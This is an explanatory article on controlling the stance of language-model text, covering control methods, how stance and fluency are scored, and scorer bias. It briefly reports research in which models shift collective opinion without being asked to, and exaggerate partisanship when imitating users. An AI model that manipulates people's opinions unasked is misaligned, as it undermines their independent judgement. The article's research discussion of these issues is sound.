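# Stance control and fluency in text generated by language models

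## What it means to control the stance of generated text

Stance control means steering a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that its text takes a chosen position on a subject such as a candidate, a policy, an event or a factual claim. The position is usually for or against. Stance control is part of controllable text generation, a field in which researchers also steer the sentiment, topic, style or safety of what a model writes. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) say that text in this field must both meet the condition set for it and stay fluent, helpful and varied. These requirements can conflict, because a model steered strongly towards one side may repeat itself, make grammatical errors or drift away from the question.

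Suppose a town is about to vote on a transport levy of sixty dollars a year per household. A resident writes online, "Sixty dollars for buses? The number 14 is half empty every time I see it. Why should I vote for this?" Somebody then asks a language model for a reply that supports the levy. Here are four replies the model might give.

| Reply | Text | Supports the levy | Reads naturally | Fits the post |
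|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Fair question. The levy would pay for more frequent buses, including the 14, but sixty dollars matters more to some households than to others. Have a look at the council's plan before you decide." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repetitive | "Vote yes, because the 14 needs the levy. The levy helps the 14, and helping the 14 is why the levy helps. The 14 needs the levy, so vote yes on the levy." | Yes | No | Yes |
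| Off-topic | "I'm voting yes on the levy. The choir sang outside the station on Saturday and half the town stopped to listen. What a lovely afternoon that was." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Successful | "I'm voting yes. The 14 is half empty because it comes once an hour, and the levy pays for one every fifteen minutes. I spend more than sixty dollars a year on parking." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How a language model writes

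A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens that came before. The software around the model then picks one, usually by a random draw in which likelier tokens have a better chance. This draw is known as sampling. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities at each step:

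P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a reply to the resident has reached "I'm voting". The model might give "no" a probability of 0.5 and "yes" 0.3, with the other 0.2 spread over all other options. Over many draws, about three replies in ten would continue with "yes". The chosen word then becomes part of the text on which the model bases its later probabilities, so the rest of the reply depends on it. Because the same request can produce replies on both sides, the success of stance control depends on how many replies take the requested stance, not on any single reply.

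Control adds a condition, which Liang and colleagues write as C, to every factor in the product, so that p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) becomes p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, C). If C stands for "supports the levy", the probability of "yes" after "I'm voting" might rise from 0.3 to 0.9. The probabilities without any such condition are the model's base distribution. Many words in a reply have little to do with either side. For example, a sensible writer continues "The number" with "14" whatever they think of the levy.

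### Stance, sentiment, topic and ideology

In *Stance Detection*, a guide for political scientists, Burnham (2023) starts from the linguists Biber and Finegan's definition of stance as a person's "attitudes, feelings, judgments, or commitment" towards a proposition. He then simplifies it to a more practical definition of stance as how an individual would answer a proposition. For example, "I'm voting yes" answers the proposition "Will you vote for the levy?" without expressing any feeling.

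Stance needs a target, and the same words can take opposite stances towards different targets. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, give the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field. The tweet favours Bush, and a reader can infer that its author opposes Donald Trump, whom it never names. A reply also takes a position on the post above it. *MMDS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read social media exchanges, labels replies by their relation to the parent post: agree, disagree, elaborate, query, neutral or unrelated. Under that scheme, the successful reply to the resident counts as "disagree", although it supports the levy. Anyone who asks a model for "a supportive reply" therefore has to say what the reply should support.

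The usual labels for stance towards a target are favour, against and neither. "Neither" covers both text that is openly neutral and text that gives no clue to its stance. When Mohammad and colleagues had people label more than 4,000 tweets on five targets, fewer than 1% gave positive evidence of neutrality, and the researchers merged the two categories. Generated text may well differ, since the neutral reply in the table is deliberately balanced and people arguing on Twitter seldom are.

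A machine-written reply may have no voter behind it, so it can also be unclear whose stance it expresses. Under Burnham's definition of stance detection, a text expresses a stance if a human reader with the relevant context would infer support for that stance, whether or not anyone holds it. The inference depends on context, and Burnham found that people who labelled texts for approval of Trump disagreed on 34.0% of the texts that did not mention him, compared with 19.5% of those that did. A writer who wants readers to recognise the stance therefore has good reason to name the target, as the repetitive reply does five times in three sentences.

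People often mistake sentiment, the positive or negative emotional tone of a text, for stance. A gloomy reply can support the levy ("I dread another winter at that bus stop, and it will be worse if this fails"), while a cheerful one can oppose it ("So glad we finally get to vote this tax down!"). In *Stance Detection on Social Media*, AlDayel and Magdy (2020) counted how often this happens in tweets labelled by Mohammad and colleagues. Only about 35% of the tweets in favour of a target had positive sentiment. On the target "climate change is a real concern", half the tweets were negative and 59% agreed with the claim. AlDayel and Magdy measured the association between sentiment and stance labels at 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 and read this as a strong sign of independence. That somewhat overstates the result, since an association of 0.12 is weak but unlikely to be due to chance in a sample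 of this size.

In an earlier experiment on the same tweets, Mohammad and colleagues measured more exactly how well stance can be predicted from sentiment alone. They assumed perfect knowledge of the sentiment and used the best possible rule for converting it into stance on each target. They reported F-scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a system finds more of the texts with a given label and raises fewer false alarms. Averaged over the five targets, the sentiment rule scored 53.1, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the most common stance and 58.0 for a simple classifier trained on sequences of words and letters. Results varied widely by target. For Hillary Clinton, the sentiment rule scored 62.2 and beat the classifier's 58.6, but for the legalisation of abortion it scored 41.3, hardly better than guessing, while the classifier scored 66.4. Because how well tone predicts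 stance depends on the target, a method that controls tone may control stance quite well on one subject and fail on another.

Topic is a simpler property than stance. It is what a text is about, and all sides of a dispute share it. The neutral reply and the successful reply are both about the levy and the number 14, so a method that only kept a model on the topic of local transport could produce either.

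Ideology is broader than stance. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, reviewed 227 papers to clarify the terms researchers use for viewpoints in text. They describe ideology as a stable system of ideas that a group shares and applies to many subjects, while a stance varies from person to person and concerns a particular target. A resident who dislikes taxes on principle may still vote for the levy because her mother rides the 14. Asking a model to write "as a conservative" is therefore an indirect and unreliable way to request a stance on the levy. Daffara and colleagues also discuss a text warning that a firearm ban "will only cause deaths of innocent citizens". Its tone is negative and fearful, its stance is in favour of gun ownership, and only a reader who knows American politics would recognise its ideology as right-wing.

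### The task

With these terms the task can take a formal shape. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Stance-Driven Multimodal Controlled Statement Generation*, define it for posts with pictures: given a text, an image, a target and a stance label, the model must generate a response that takes that stance towards the target. They built a dataset for the purpose from 1,039 posts by Kamala Harris and Donald Trump during the 2024 presidential campaign, together with 25,025 comments that people wrote underneath. Leaving the image aside, and writing x for the context, t for the target, s for the stance and r for the reply, the model draws

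r ~ p(r | x, t, s)

where the sign ~ means "sampled from". In the example, x is the resident's post, t is the levy and s is "for".

The formula gives only the inputs and the output. A good r must also take stance s towards t, read naturally, and fit x. These three requirements correspond to the last three columns of the table. The share of replies that meet the first is the method's stance controllability. The second is fluency and the third is relevance. Each needs its own measure, because success on one does not guarantee success on the others. *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates response quality from control for this reason. If someone asks for a one-sided answer, a balanced one fails the request, but a judge who looks for helpfulness, accuracy and detail can still rate it highly.

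Li and colleagues found such failures in Vicuna 7B, a small open model from 2023. A user with religious objections asked it to argue against compulsory organ donation, and it tried to persuade the user that donation was good. They add that outright failures were few even among the models of that time, so the case illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurred. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) examines what more recent models write when nobody requests a side. A small model from Google's Gemma 3 family leaned clearly to one side in nearly all its answers, and a version three times as large did so in slightly more than half. The larger models were closer to the centre. Neutral replies may therefore be nearer to their default, though this does not mean that they would refuse a request for a one-sided reply.

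### Four ways of exerting control

**Prompting** puts the request in the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. The model may not follow the request, so it is sensible to check the output. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), for instance, prompts for a "natural conversational reply" of two to five sentences that supports a given view without hedging, then checks every reply and discards refusals and hedged replies.

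**Fine-tuning** trains a model further on examples of the desired text, which changes its parameters, the numbers it learned earlier. Li and colleagues trained a model on statements from both sides of several hundred controversial topics, each paired with an instruction that names the side. The model is meant to learn to write for whichever side the instruction names, without acquiring an opinion.

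**Decoding-time control** changes the next-token probabilities as the model generates text, without changing its parameters. Often a second model estimates which tokens suit the requested attribute, and the software raises their probabilities before sampling the next token. In the levy reply, it would raise the probability of "yes" after "I'm voting".

**Activation steering** changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output probabilities, without retraining the model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes the method as adding a direction vector, a fixed list of numbers that represents the desired behaviour, to the activations at specific layers.

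Decoding-time control and activation steering usually have a control strength, a number that sets how strongly they affect the text, whereas a prompt can be adjusted only through its wording. The methods are not sharply distinct, though. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that a prompt is itself a type of activation steering whose effect varies from token to token.

Most research on these methods has controlled attributes other than stance. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) searched the main archive of language technology papers in September 2023 and found 110 that introduced a new model or control method. These papers most often controlled sentiment, topic and the inclusion of given keywords. Results on sentiment are useful evidence about how control affects fluency, but they are weaker evidence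 about stance, for the reasons the abortion tweets illustrate.

### Why people want it, and why it worries others

Li and colleagues want models to help people argue their own views, including minority views that a model might otherwise smooth into a "safe" middle ground. A student preparing for a debate has a similar need, since she must practise against the side she does not hold. Researchers also use stance control to simulate public discussion, and a simulation would be of little use if half the participants slid towards neutrality. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) requires each simulated user to write posts of under 280 characters that strictly reflect its assigned beliefs.

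People who want to influence others can use the same ability. Wang and colleagues list "shaping public opinion and commercial marketing" among the applications of their task. A model may influence opinion even when no one asks it to favor a particular side. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by examining models that were told only to turn a user's argument into a post, or to make an existing post more polished or engaging.

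The more familiar worry is the mass production of partisan comments. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that more than 20,000 comments against the proposal had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments, according to Canary Media. It is less clear how much of the wording came from a language model. Planning Magazine wrote only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails, and CiviClick denies that it used AI to fabricate messages or sent any without consent. Fluency is useful to such a campaign because officials can easily discount thousands of near-identical or garbled letters. Studies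 of persuasion are needed to tell whether fluent letters change minds.

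## How stance control is scored

To measure stance controllability, a person or a program has to decide whether each reply takes the requested stance. Li and colleagues use a controllability score for DebaTune, the model they trained to argue either side, and Wang and colleagues use a classifier score for StanceGen2024, their dataset of campaign posts. Each score reduces the decision to a single number that combines the direction, strength and target of the stance, although a reply can get each of these right or wrong separately.

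### Direction, strength and target

Suppose a campaigner wants a model to express mild support for the transport levy, because she expects a hard sell to annoy the resident who complained about the half-empty bus. The model might give her any of these replies.

| Reply | Direction | Strength | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm leaning towards yes. Sixty dollars is a lot, but the 14 won't fill up while it only comes once an hour." | Right | Right | Right |
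| "Anyone who votes against this levy hates this town." | Right | Too strong | Right |
| "I'm leaning towards no. I'd like more buses, but not at that price." | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "I've rather come round to the number 14. The drivers are lovely." | Right | Right | Wrong |

A score that counts supportive replies would give the accusation about hating the town as much credit as the mild reply. A scorer that relies on friendly words might also give credit to the praise for the drivers.

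Recording the strength of a stance requires a finer scale. *IssueBench* (2025), which tests the stances models take when they help people write, uses five steps, from "only pro" through "neutral/ambivalent" to "only con". *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) used seven to track the opinions of simulated people in group discussions. The extra steps leave more room for disagreement. When one of the researchers labelled 1,473 texts by hand, the automatic scorer's label matched in 61.8% of cases and was within one step in 92.5%. Most of its errors were towards the more extreme label, so using it to measure exaggeration would give a somewhat inflated result.

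Scorers can also fail to use the target. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which, on many standard datasets, a classifier without access to the target matched or beat classifiers that had it. Certain words and tones in those datasets were associated with certain stances, so the classifier could predict stance without the target. In new tests on replies to rumours, even classifiers given the target did poorly when the stance depended on it.

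### Three kinds of scorer

A trained stance classifier is a model, usually small, that has learned from texts labelled by people. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it may recognise one side better than the other. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compared a trained scorer with human ratings of 100 messages about whether people cause climate change. The scorer reliably picked out strong agreement but was noisier on sceptical messages. Such a scorer could make a method seem better at arguing for the claim than against it, even if the method was equally good at both.

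An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the text, the target and the scale in a prompt. Researchers can give it a new target without collecting new training data. Its accuracy depends on the model and the prompt. *IssueBench* compared 13 models under eight prompting set-ups, and the best combination reached an F-score of 0.77 out of 1, averaged over the five classes.

Judges also disagree with one another. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models political questions in wording associated with one side or the other, then had three LLM judges score the written answers. Pairs of judges chose the same category (anti, neutral or pro) for 70–78% of answers from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but for only 40–58% of answers from closed models.

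How much the choice of judge matters depends on the quantity a study reports. The average shift in stance hardly changed between judges, and all 60 effects were positive and significant with every judge. However, the share of open-weight answer pairs in which the model switched sides ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. Stance controllability is similar to this share because it counts texts on one side of a cutoff, and many texts lie close to it. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies with different judges is therefore weak evidence of a difference between their methods.

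A judge may also have political leanings, which *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) treats as inseparable from the judge's labels. As a precaution, it uses judges developed in China, the EU and the US, none of which shares a developer with the models under test, and decides each label by majority vote. The judges agreed least about the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the Chinese judge, a DeepSeek model, deviated most from the others. A majority vote can outweigh one judge's leaning but not a leaning that most of the judges share.

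Researchers check other scoring methods against labels from human raters, but human raters disagree too, as Burnham's did about Trump. *Stakeholder Suite* (2025), which describes software for mapping public debates, cites an estimate that people reach an F-score of 0.81 when labeling stance across different topics. Human labels are also expensive, so samples are small and the raters are often the researchers themselves. Members of Macmillan-Scott's team rated 200 answers, and their consensus was on the same side as the middle score of the three judges in 80.5% of cases.

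### Correcting for scorer error

If researchers know how often a scorer errs, they can estimate the true rate of control from the observed one. Let t be the true share of replies that take the requested stance. Let s be the scorer's sensitivity, the share of those replies that it recognises, and c its specificity, the share of all other replies that it correctly rejects. The scorer credits the successes it recognises and the failures it wrongly accepts:

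observed rate = t·s + (1 − t)(1 − c)

Solving for t gives

t = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies this correction to LLM judges. The correction comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

If a scorer credits 93% of a method's replies, and s and c are both 0.95, then t = (0.93 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.88 / 0.90, or about 0.98. The true rate is higher than the scored rate because the scorer rejects some good replies and there are few bad ones for it to accept by mistake.

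If s and c are both 0.90 and the scorer credits 93% of replies with the requested stance, the formula gives 0.83 / 0.80, or about 1.04, which is impossible for a share. The scorer would be expected to credit only 90% even if every reply took the requested stance. In a sample of 100 replies, the extra three could easily be luck. In a sample of 1,000, the gap is about three standard errors, and the likely explanation is that the generated texts are easier to classify than the texts on which the classifier was tested. Lee and colleagues cut off confidence limits that fall outside the range from 0 to 1. That is reasonable for the final estimate, but researchers should also report the uncorrected result, because an impossible value can be a sign that s and c are wrong for the generated texts.

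Scorer error can make a weak method look better than it is and a strong one look worse. Lee and colleagues show that the observed rate is too high when the true rate t is below (1 − c) / (2 − s − c) and too low when t is above it. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.7, the crossover is at t = 0.75. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the observed rate as (s + c − 1)t + (1 − c), so scorer error multiplies the difference between two methods by s + c − 1. If s and c are both 0.90 for each method, a true difference of ten percentage points shrinks to eight.

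The correction requires estimates of s and c, which can only come from texts that both people and the scorer have labelled. In an example from Lee and colleagues, narrowing the confidence interval for t to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 such texts, however many replies the scorer has processed.

A scorer's specificity for stance depends on how replies fail. A reply can fail by opposing the levy or by hedging, and a scorer is more likely to mistake a hedge for support. A scorer might have a sensitivity of 0.95 and reject 99% of opposing replies but only 70% of hedged ones. If it credits 80% of a method's output, t is 0.84 when all the failures are opposing replies and 0.77 when they are all hedges. Researchers who measure specificity on clear arguments for and against would get 0.84, even if the model usually fails by hedging.

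### When a scorer's accuracy does not carry over

The correction assumes that the scorer is as accurate on the generated replies as on the texts used to measure its errors. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, explain why this assumption can fail. They studied control of toxicity, not stance, by filtering, which means generating several texts and keeping one that a classifier accepts. They assume that the true relation between a text and its label is the same everywhere, but that each prompt produces a different mixture of texts. A classifier trained on one mixture may rely on a cue that predicts the label only in that mixture. For example, if rude comments on a forum tend to contain grammatical errors, the classifier may learn to detect errors and then accept abuse that is fluently written.

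Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier on news-site comments after GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had added grammatical mistakes to the toxic ones. When they tested it on comments where the non-toxic ones had the mistakes instead, accuracy fell to 6%, far worse than random guessing.

They also took a classifier trained on the ordinary comments and tested it on text written by GPT-3, using human labels as the standard. Its F-score was 0.54 on continuations of sentences from the web and 0.16 on angry statements that GPT-3 had invented for people in various professions. Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, also agreed less with human raters on the angry statements, scoring 0.15 compared with 0.36 on the continuations (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

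The researchers tried to fix this with invariant learning, which trains a classifier on several different sets of text and penalises it for relying on cues that work in only some of them. In the grammar test, this raised accuracy from 6% to 16% at best. On the GPT-3 text, it brought a significant improvement only for the angry statements, and only when the researchers could tune the method on samples of the text it would later classify. Anyone scoring stance is therefore safer labelling some of the generated replies by hand than trusting accuracy measured on tweets.

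One sample may not be enough when researchers compare methods. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong, and summarised their quality as s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Applying one shared correction to both models here could make the better model appear worse with high confidence. The same could happen in stance control if one method produces blunt slogans and another produces careful arguments. It could also happen within one method, since raising the control strength changes the kind of text being scored.

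### Circular scoring

A more basic problem arises when the classifier that scores the texts, or a similar one, was also used to produce them, by labelling the training data, filtering the outputs, or both. Suppose it wrongly classifies any warm remark about buses as support for the levy. A model trained on its labels learns to write such remarks, the filter keeps them, and the final score counts them as successes.

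An example shows how much filtering alone can affect the score. Suppose 700 of 1,000 replies support the levy, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. Used as a filter, it keeps 630 of the supportive replies and 30 of the others. If the same classifier then scores those 660 replies, it accepts them all and gives a score of 100%, although the true rate is 95%. A second classifier with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would give a score of 86%, which the correction formula would adjust to 95%. A classifier trained on similar data would share some of the first one's errors, so its score would fall between 86% and 100%.

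In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) had GPT-4 write comments for two Reddit forums from the 2016 US election, one devoted to Donald Trump and one to Hillary Clinton. They then used the same model to label each comment as for, against or neutral towards the candidate. More than half the comments were supportive when the prompt contained an invented history of supporting the forum's candidate, but fewer than 30% were opposed when the history was hostile.

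Cirulli and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 creates consensus more easily than dissent. They may be right, but a model that tends not to write dissent may also fail to recognise it. The only example of an opposing comment in the labelling prompt was an obscene insult, so the labelling may also have missed milder opposition. Human labels on a sample of the comments would help to show whether the comments contained little dissent or the labelling missed it.

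Fadel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their test of three ways to stop simulated discussions from converging on one opinion. Two of the methods used the stance scorer to help decide how participants' views developed, and the same scorer then measured how varied those views remained. The researchers warn that gains measured this way are not independent of the scorer. One of these two methods preserved more variety than the baseline in 84 of 108 discussions, the most of any method. The other did so in only 65, counting participants' public statements, while a method that changed only the prompt did so in 74. Using the same scorer for both steps did not guarantee a high score, but it makes the 84 hard to interpret.

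Milder overlap is common. All three judges in Macmillan-Scott's study were also among the ten models whose answers they scored.

### Why a direction-only score rewards exaggeration

A scorer that records only the direction of a stance, and not its strength, can reward the wrong behaviour even if it is accurate and independent. When the campaigner asks for mild support, such a scorer gives full credit to any supportive reply, however extreme. It is also less likely to mistake a vehement reply than a mild one for neutral. Anyone who adjusts a method to maximise this score therefore has a reason to make its replies more extreme, as long as they remain recognisable as support.

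Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, measured exaggeration by comparing models with the people they imitated. They chose 1,186 users with at least 50 tweets each from a public collection of 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 US presidential election. A stance classifier labelled tweets as pro-Republican (+1), neutral (0) or pro-Democratic (−1), and each user's leaning was the average over 50 tweets. Six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families, then replied to the same tweets as the users had, and the classifier labelled those replies too.

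The models wrote replies under two prompts. The "zero shot" prompt gave only the user's leaning, as a number with an explanation of the scale. The "few shot" prompt replaced the number with the user's name, biography and 30 of their tweets. When DeepSeek imitated Republican users, the share of pro-Republican replies rose from about 45% under the first prompt to 95% under the second. When it imitated neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

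The two prompts differ in more than the amount of detail. The first told the model that the user was close to neutral, which amounts to a request for neutrality, and the second did not. Removing that statement may explain part of the fall from 71% to 13%. Comparing the model's replies with those of the real users avoids this problem. The paper's supplement shows that about 48% of the users' own replies were neutral, compared with only 8% of the larger DeepSeek model's replies under the second prompt. The neutral share was also lower under the second prompt than under the first for every other model except the larger Gemini, where it rose from 30% to 36%.

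The models exaggerated style as well as stance. About one in eight of the users' pro-Democratic tweets contained an emoji, but half of the larger Mistral model's did under the second prompt. Rainbow emojis appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's tweets as in real ones. About 5% of the users' replies were toxic by the study's measure, and the Gemini models exceeded that rate once they were given users' tweets.

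To compare stances, Nudo and colleagues devised a measure called ideological consistency. They first put each user into a class: +1 if the leaning is above 0.25, −1 if it is below −0.25, and 0 otherwise. For each reply they then calculated

loss = |user's class − reply's label| / 2

Consistency is 1 minus the average loss. A user with 20 pro-Republican tweets, 28 neutral ones and 2 pro-Democratic ones has a leaning of 18/50, or 0.36, which puts her in class +1. If she keeps replying in the same proportions, her average loss is 0.32 and her consistency is 0.68. A model that answers every tweet with a pro-Republican slogan scores a perfect 1, which is higher than the user's own score.

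Nudo and colleagues therefore treat a score close to 1 as a sign of caricature and compare each model's score with the users' own. The measure also deducts only half a point for a partisan reply written for a neutral user (class 0), so a model that never wrote a neutral reply for these users would still score 0.5 on them.

One alternative is to measure the distance between the strength requested and the strength delivered, but this can score an error of direction the same as an error of strength. On the seven-step scale of Fadel and colleagues, which runs from −1 to +1, "leans for" is about +0.33 and "strongly for" is +1. If the campaigner asks for a reply that leans for the levy, a reply that is strongly for it is off by 0.67. A reply that leans against the levy is off by the same amount, although the campaigner would surely mind that error more. Direction and strength therefore need separate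 scores.

### A benchmark built from politicians' posts

WorldPOLL, the benchmark in *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), is a good example of current practice. It contains 4,600 posts from X by politicians in 23 countries, with 100 from the ruling side and 100 from the opposition in each country. It tests which stances models take when nobody assigns one, but it scores free-written replies much as a test of stance control would.

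Each model gets seven prompts about a post. Five are multiple choice and ask, in different words, whether the model supports the post's position. The other two ask for a direct reply and for a comment to accompany a repost. A judge model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, is given the post and labels each reply or comment "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". Two people checked the judge's labels on 35 posts, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge was right on 31 of the 35 replies and 28 of the 35 comments. With so few cases, its accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 95% on replies and from 64% to 90% on comments, and these ranges are too wide to usefully correct for its errors.

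The stance a model expressed often depended on the format. In a test of 2,000 cases with a smaller Gemma model, the multiple-choice answers were consistent enough to use in 1,460. The multiple-choice answer, the reply and the comment all expressed the same stance in only 48.9% of those. Two people then examined 30 cases in which the stances differed, assessing the response in each format. They attributed the difference to a wrong label from the judge in three of these 90 assessments. In 22, the response expressed weak or qualified agreement or disagreement, and in ten it missed the post's main point. In seven, it took a stance on a person, group or country instead of the action or policy under discussion. The four labels record only the direction of a stance, and much of what they left out was its strength or target.

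Osman and colleagues exclude cases in which a model's answers conflict, which makes sense when the aim is to find the model's settled views. The same rule would overstate the success of a stance control method, because an unclear reply is a failure of control. If 60 of 100 replies support the levy, 10 oppose it and 30 are unclear, the method succeeds 60% of the time. Excluding the unclear replies would raise the figure to 86%.

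### Hard cases

Sarcasm reverses the meaning of words that a classifier may rely on to detect stance. The reply "Wonderful, another sixty dollars a year so the 14 can drive around empty more often" opposes the levy even though it contains a cheerful word. A person who has read the resident's post will recognize the sarcasm, so a scorer should receive the post as well as the reply.

A hedged answer that lists both sides belongs in the middle class of the *IssueBench* scale, even if half its sentences are favourable. An answer that leans slightly is harder to score. In one WorldPOLL example, the writer of a Spanish post demands that Spain break its alliances with the US, starting with NATO. The model replies with sympathy, recommends diplomacy and expresses doubt that abandoning partners is the answer. Osman and colleagues' reviewers called this weak disagreement. The study's judge is instructed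 to decide which way a reply leans, so this one should count as "oppose", with the same weight as an outright rejection.

**A reply that only restates the assigned claim** can support the claim or merely describe it. A writer who says "The levy will improve our buses" in their own voice takes a position, while one who says "So the idea is that the levy will improve our buses" only describes it. WorldPOLL's prompts instruct models not to merely summarise or restate the post, and its judge should label descriptive replies neutral. A model told to support the levy could still score 100% for direction by copying the claim into every reply, without answering any questions about the half-empty bus.

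**An attack on one candidate** may not count as support for the other. One reply in the study by Nudo and colleagues, written by a small Gemini model, calls Joe Biden "a menace" and never mentions Trump. Most American readers would infer support for Trump. But the study's stated rule is that a message is neutral unless it explicitly supports one side, so a strict scorer would have to call this one neutral. *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) lists a dataset on the 2016 election that avoids this problem with separate labels for supporting Trump, attacking Trump, supporting Clinton and attacking Clinton. The distinction also matters to a campaign, because a voter who has read only that Biden is a menace may not vote at all.

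## How fluency and relevance are scored

Researchers usually score fluency and relevance automatically. They estimate fluency from how predictable a text is to a language model, and relevance from how closely the text resembles another text. Either estimate can rank a bad reply above a good one.

### Perplexity

The usual fluency score is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a scoring language model. The scoring model goes through the finished text and computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

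perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where Σ adds up the logarithms for all n tokens. Multiplying the n probabilities together, taking the nth root and dividing 1 by the result gives the same number.

Suppose the scoring model assigns the four tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05. Their product is 0.00025, and the fourth root of that is about 0.126. The perplexity is the reciprocal, about 7.95, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if there were eight equally likely tokens at every step.

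Researchers treat lower perplexity as a sign of fluency because garbled text tends to contain improbable tokens. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) recommends it only as a supporting measure, since a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning. Bad writing can also have low perplexity. If a model keeps repeating a phrase and each repeated token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the repeated text is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so it scores as far more fluent than an ordinary reply.

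### How repetition lowers perplexity

Generated text often gets stuck repeating the same phrase. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) examined this fault in GPT-2, a language model from the same year. For nearly all the phrases tested, including random ones, the probability of the phrase rose with each repetition. When GPT-2 was made to search for a highly probable continuation of a news story about unicorns, it wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over.

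People write less predictably than a model does when it searches for probable text. *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) also found that, in chat, replies from such a search clustered at low perplexities, while human replies spread widely and included many with high perplexities. At the other extreme, when Holtzman's team let GPT-2 draw from its full range of tokens, the text had a higher perplexity than human writing and was often incoherent. They concluded that a good method should match the perplexity of human text, so a perplexity below the human level is also a warning sign.

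Because perplexity is an average, a loop also improves the score of whatever comes before it. Adding twelve tokens with a probability of 0.9 to the four-token reply cuts its perplexity from 7.95 to about 1.8. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, showed the effect on real writing. They used GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles before and after damaging them in various ways. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8.

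The average perplexities make mild repetition look more helpful than it was, because a few passages had enormous scores. Repeating the last token once cut the average from 412 to 235, even though perplexity rose, as it should, for 70% of passages. Repeating the last ten tokens once raised perplexity for only 2.4% of passages, so the metric can miss a longer repetition even if it usually detects a single repeated token.

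Averaging can also hide a single serious error. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task in which a model copies a string of 0s and 1s. If a model of the usual design can copy the opening digits of some infinite sequence with complete certainty, however many digits it is given, then for every sufficiently long opening there is another string, different in one digit, that the model copies wrongly. As these strings get longer, the perplexity of the correct copy still falls towards 1, the best possible score, because the one wrong digit counts for less and less of the average.

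The proof is about accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to the fluency of a reply with one garbled word. If the garbled token has a probability of 0.0001 where a sensible one would have had 0.1, the perplexity of a ten-token reply doubles, while that of a hundred-token reply rises by only 7%.

### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

The same text can have very different perplexities under different scoring models, partly because models divide words into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a whole reply the same natural-log probability of −40. If one divides the reply into 20 tokens and the other into 25, the perplexities are exp(40/20) ≈ 7.4 and exp(40/25) ≈ 5.0.

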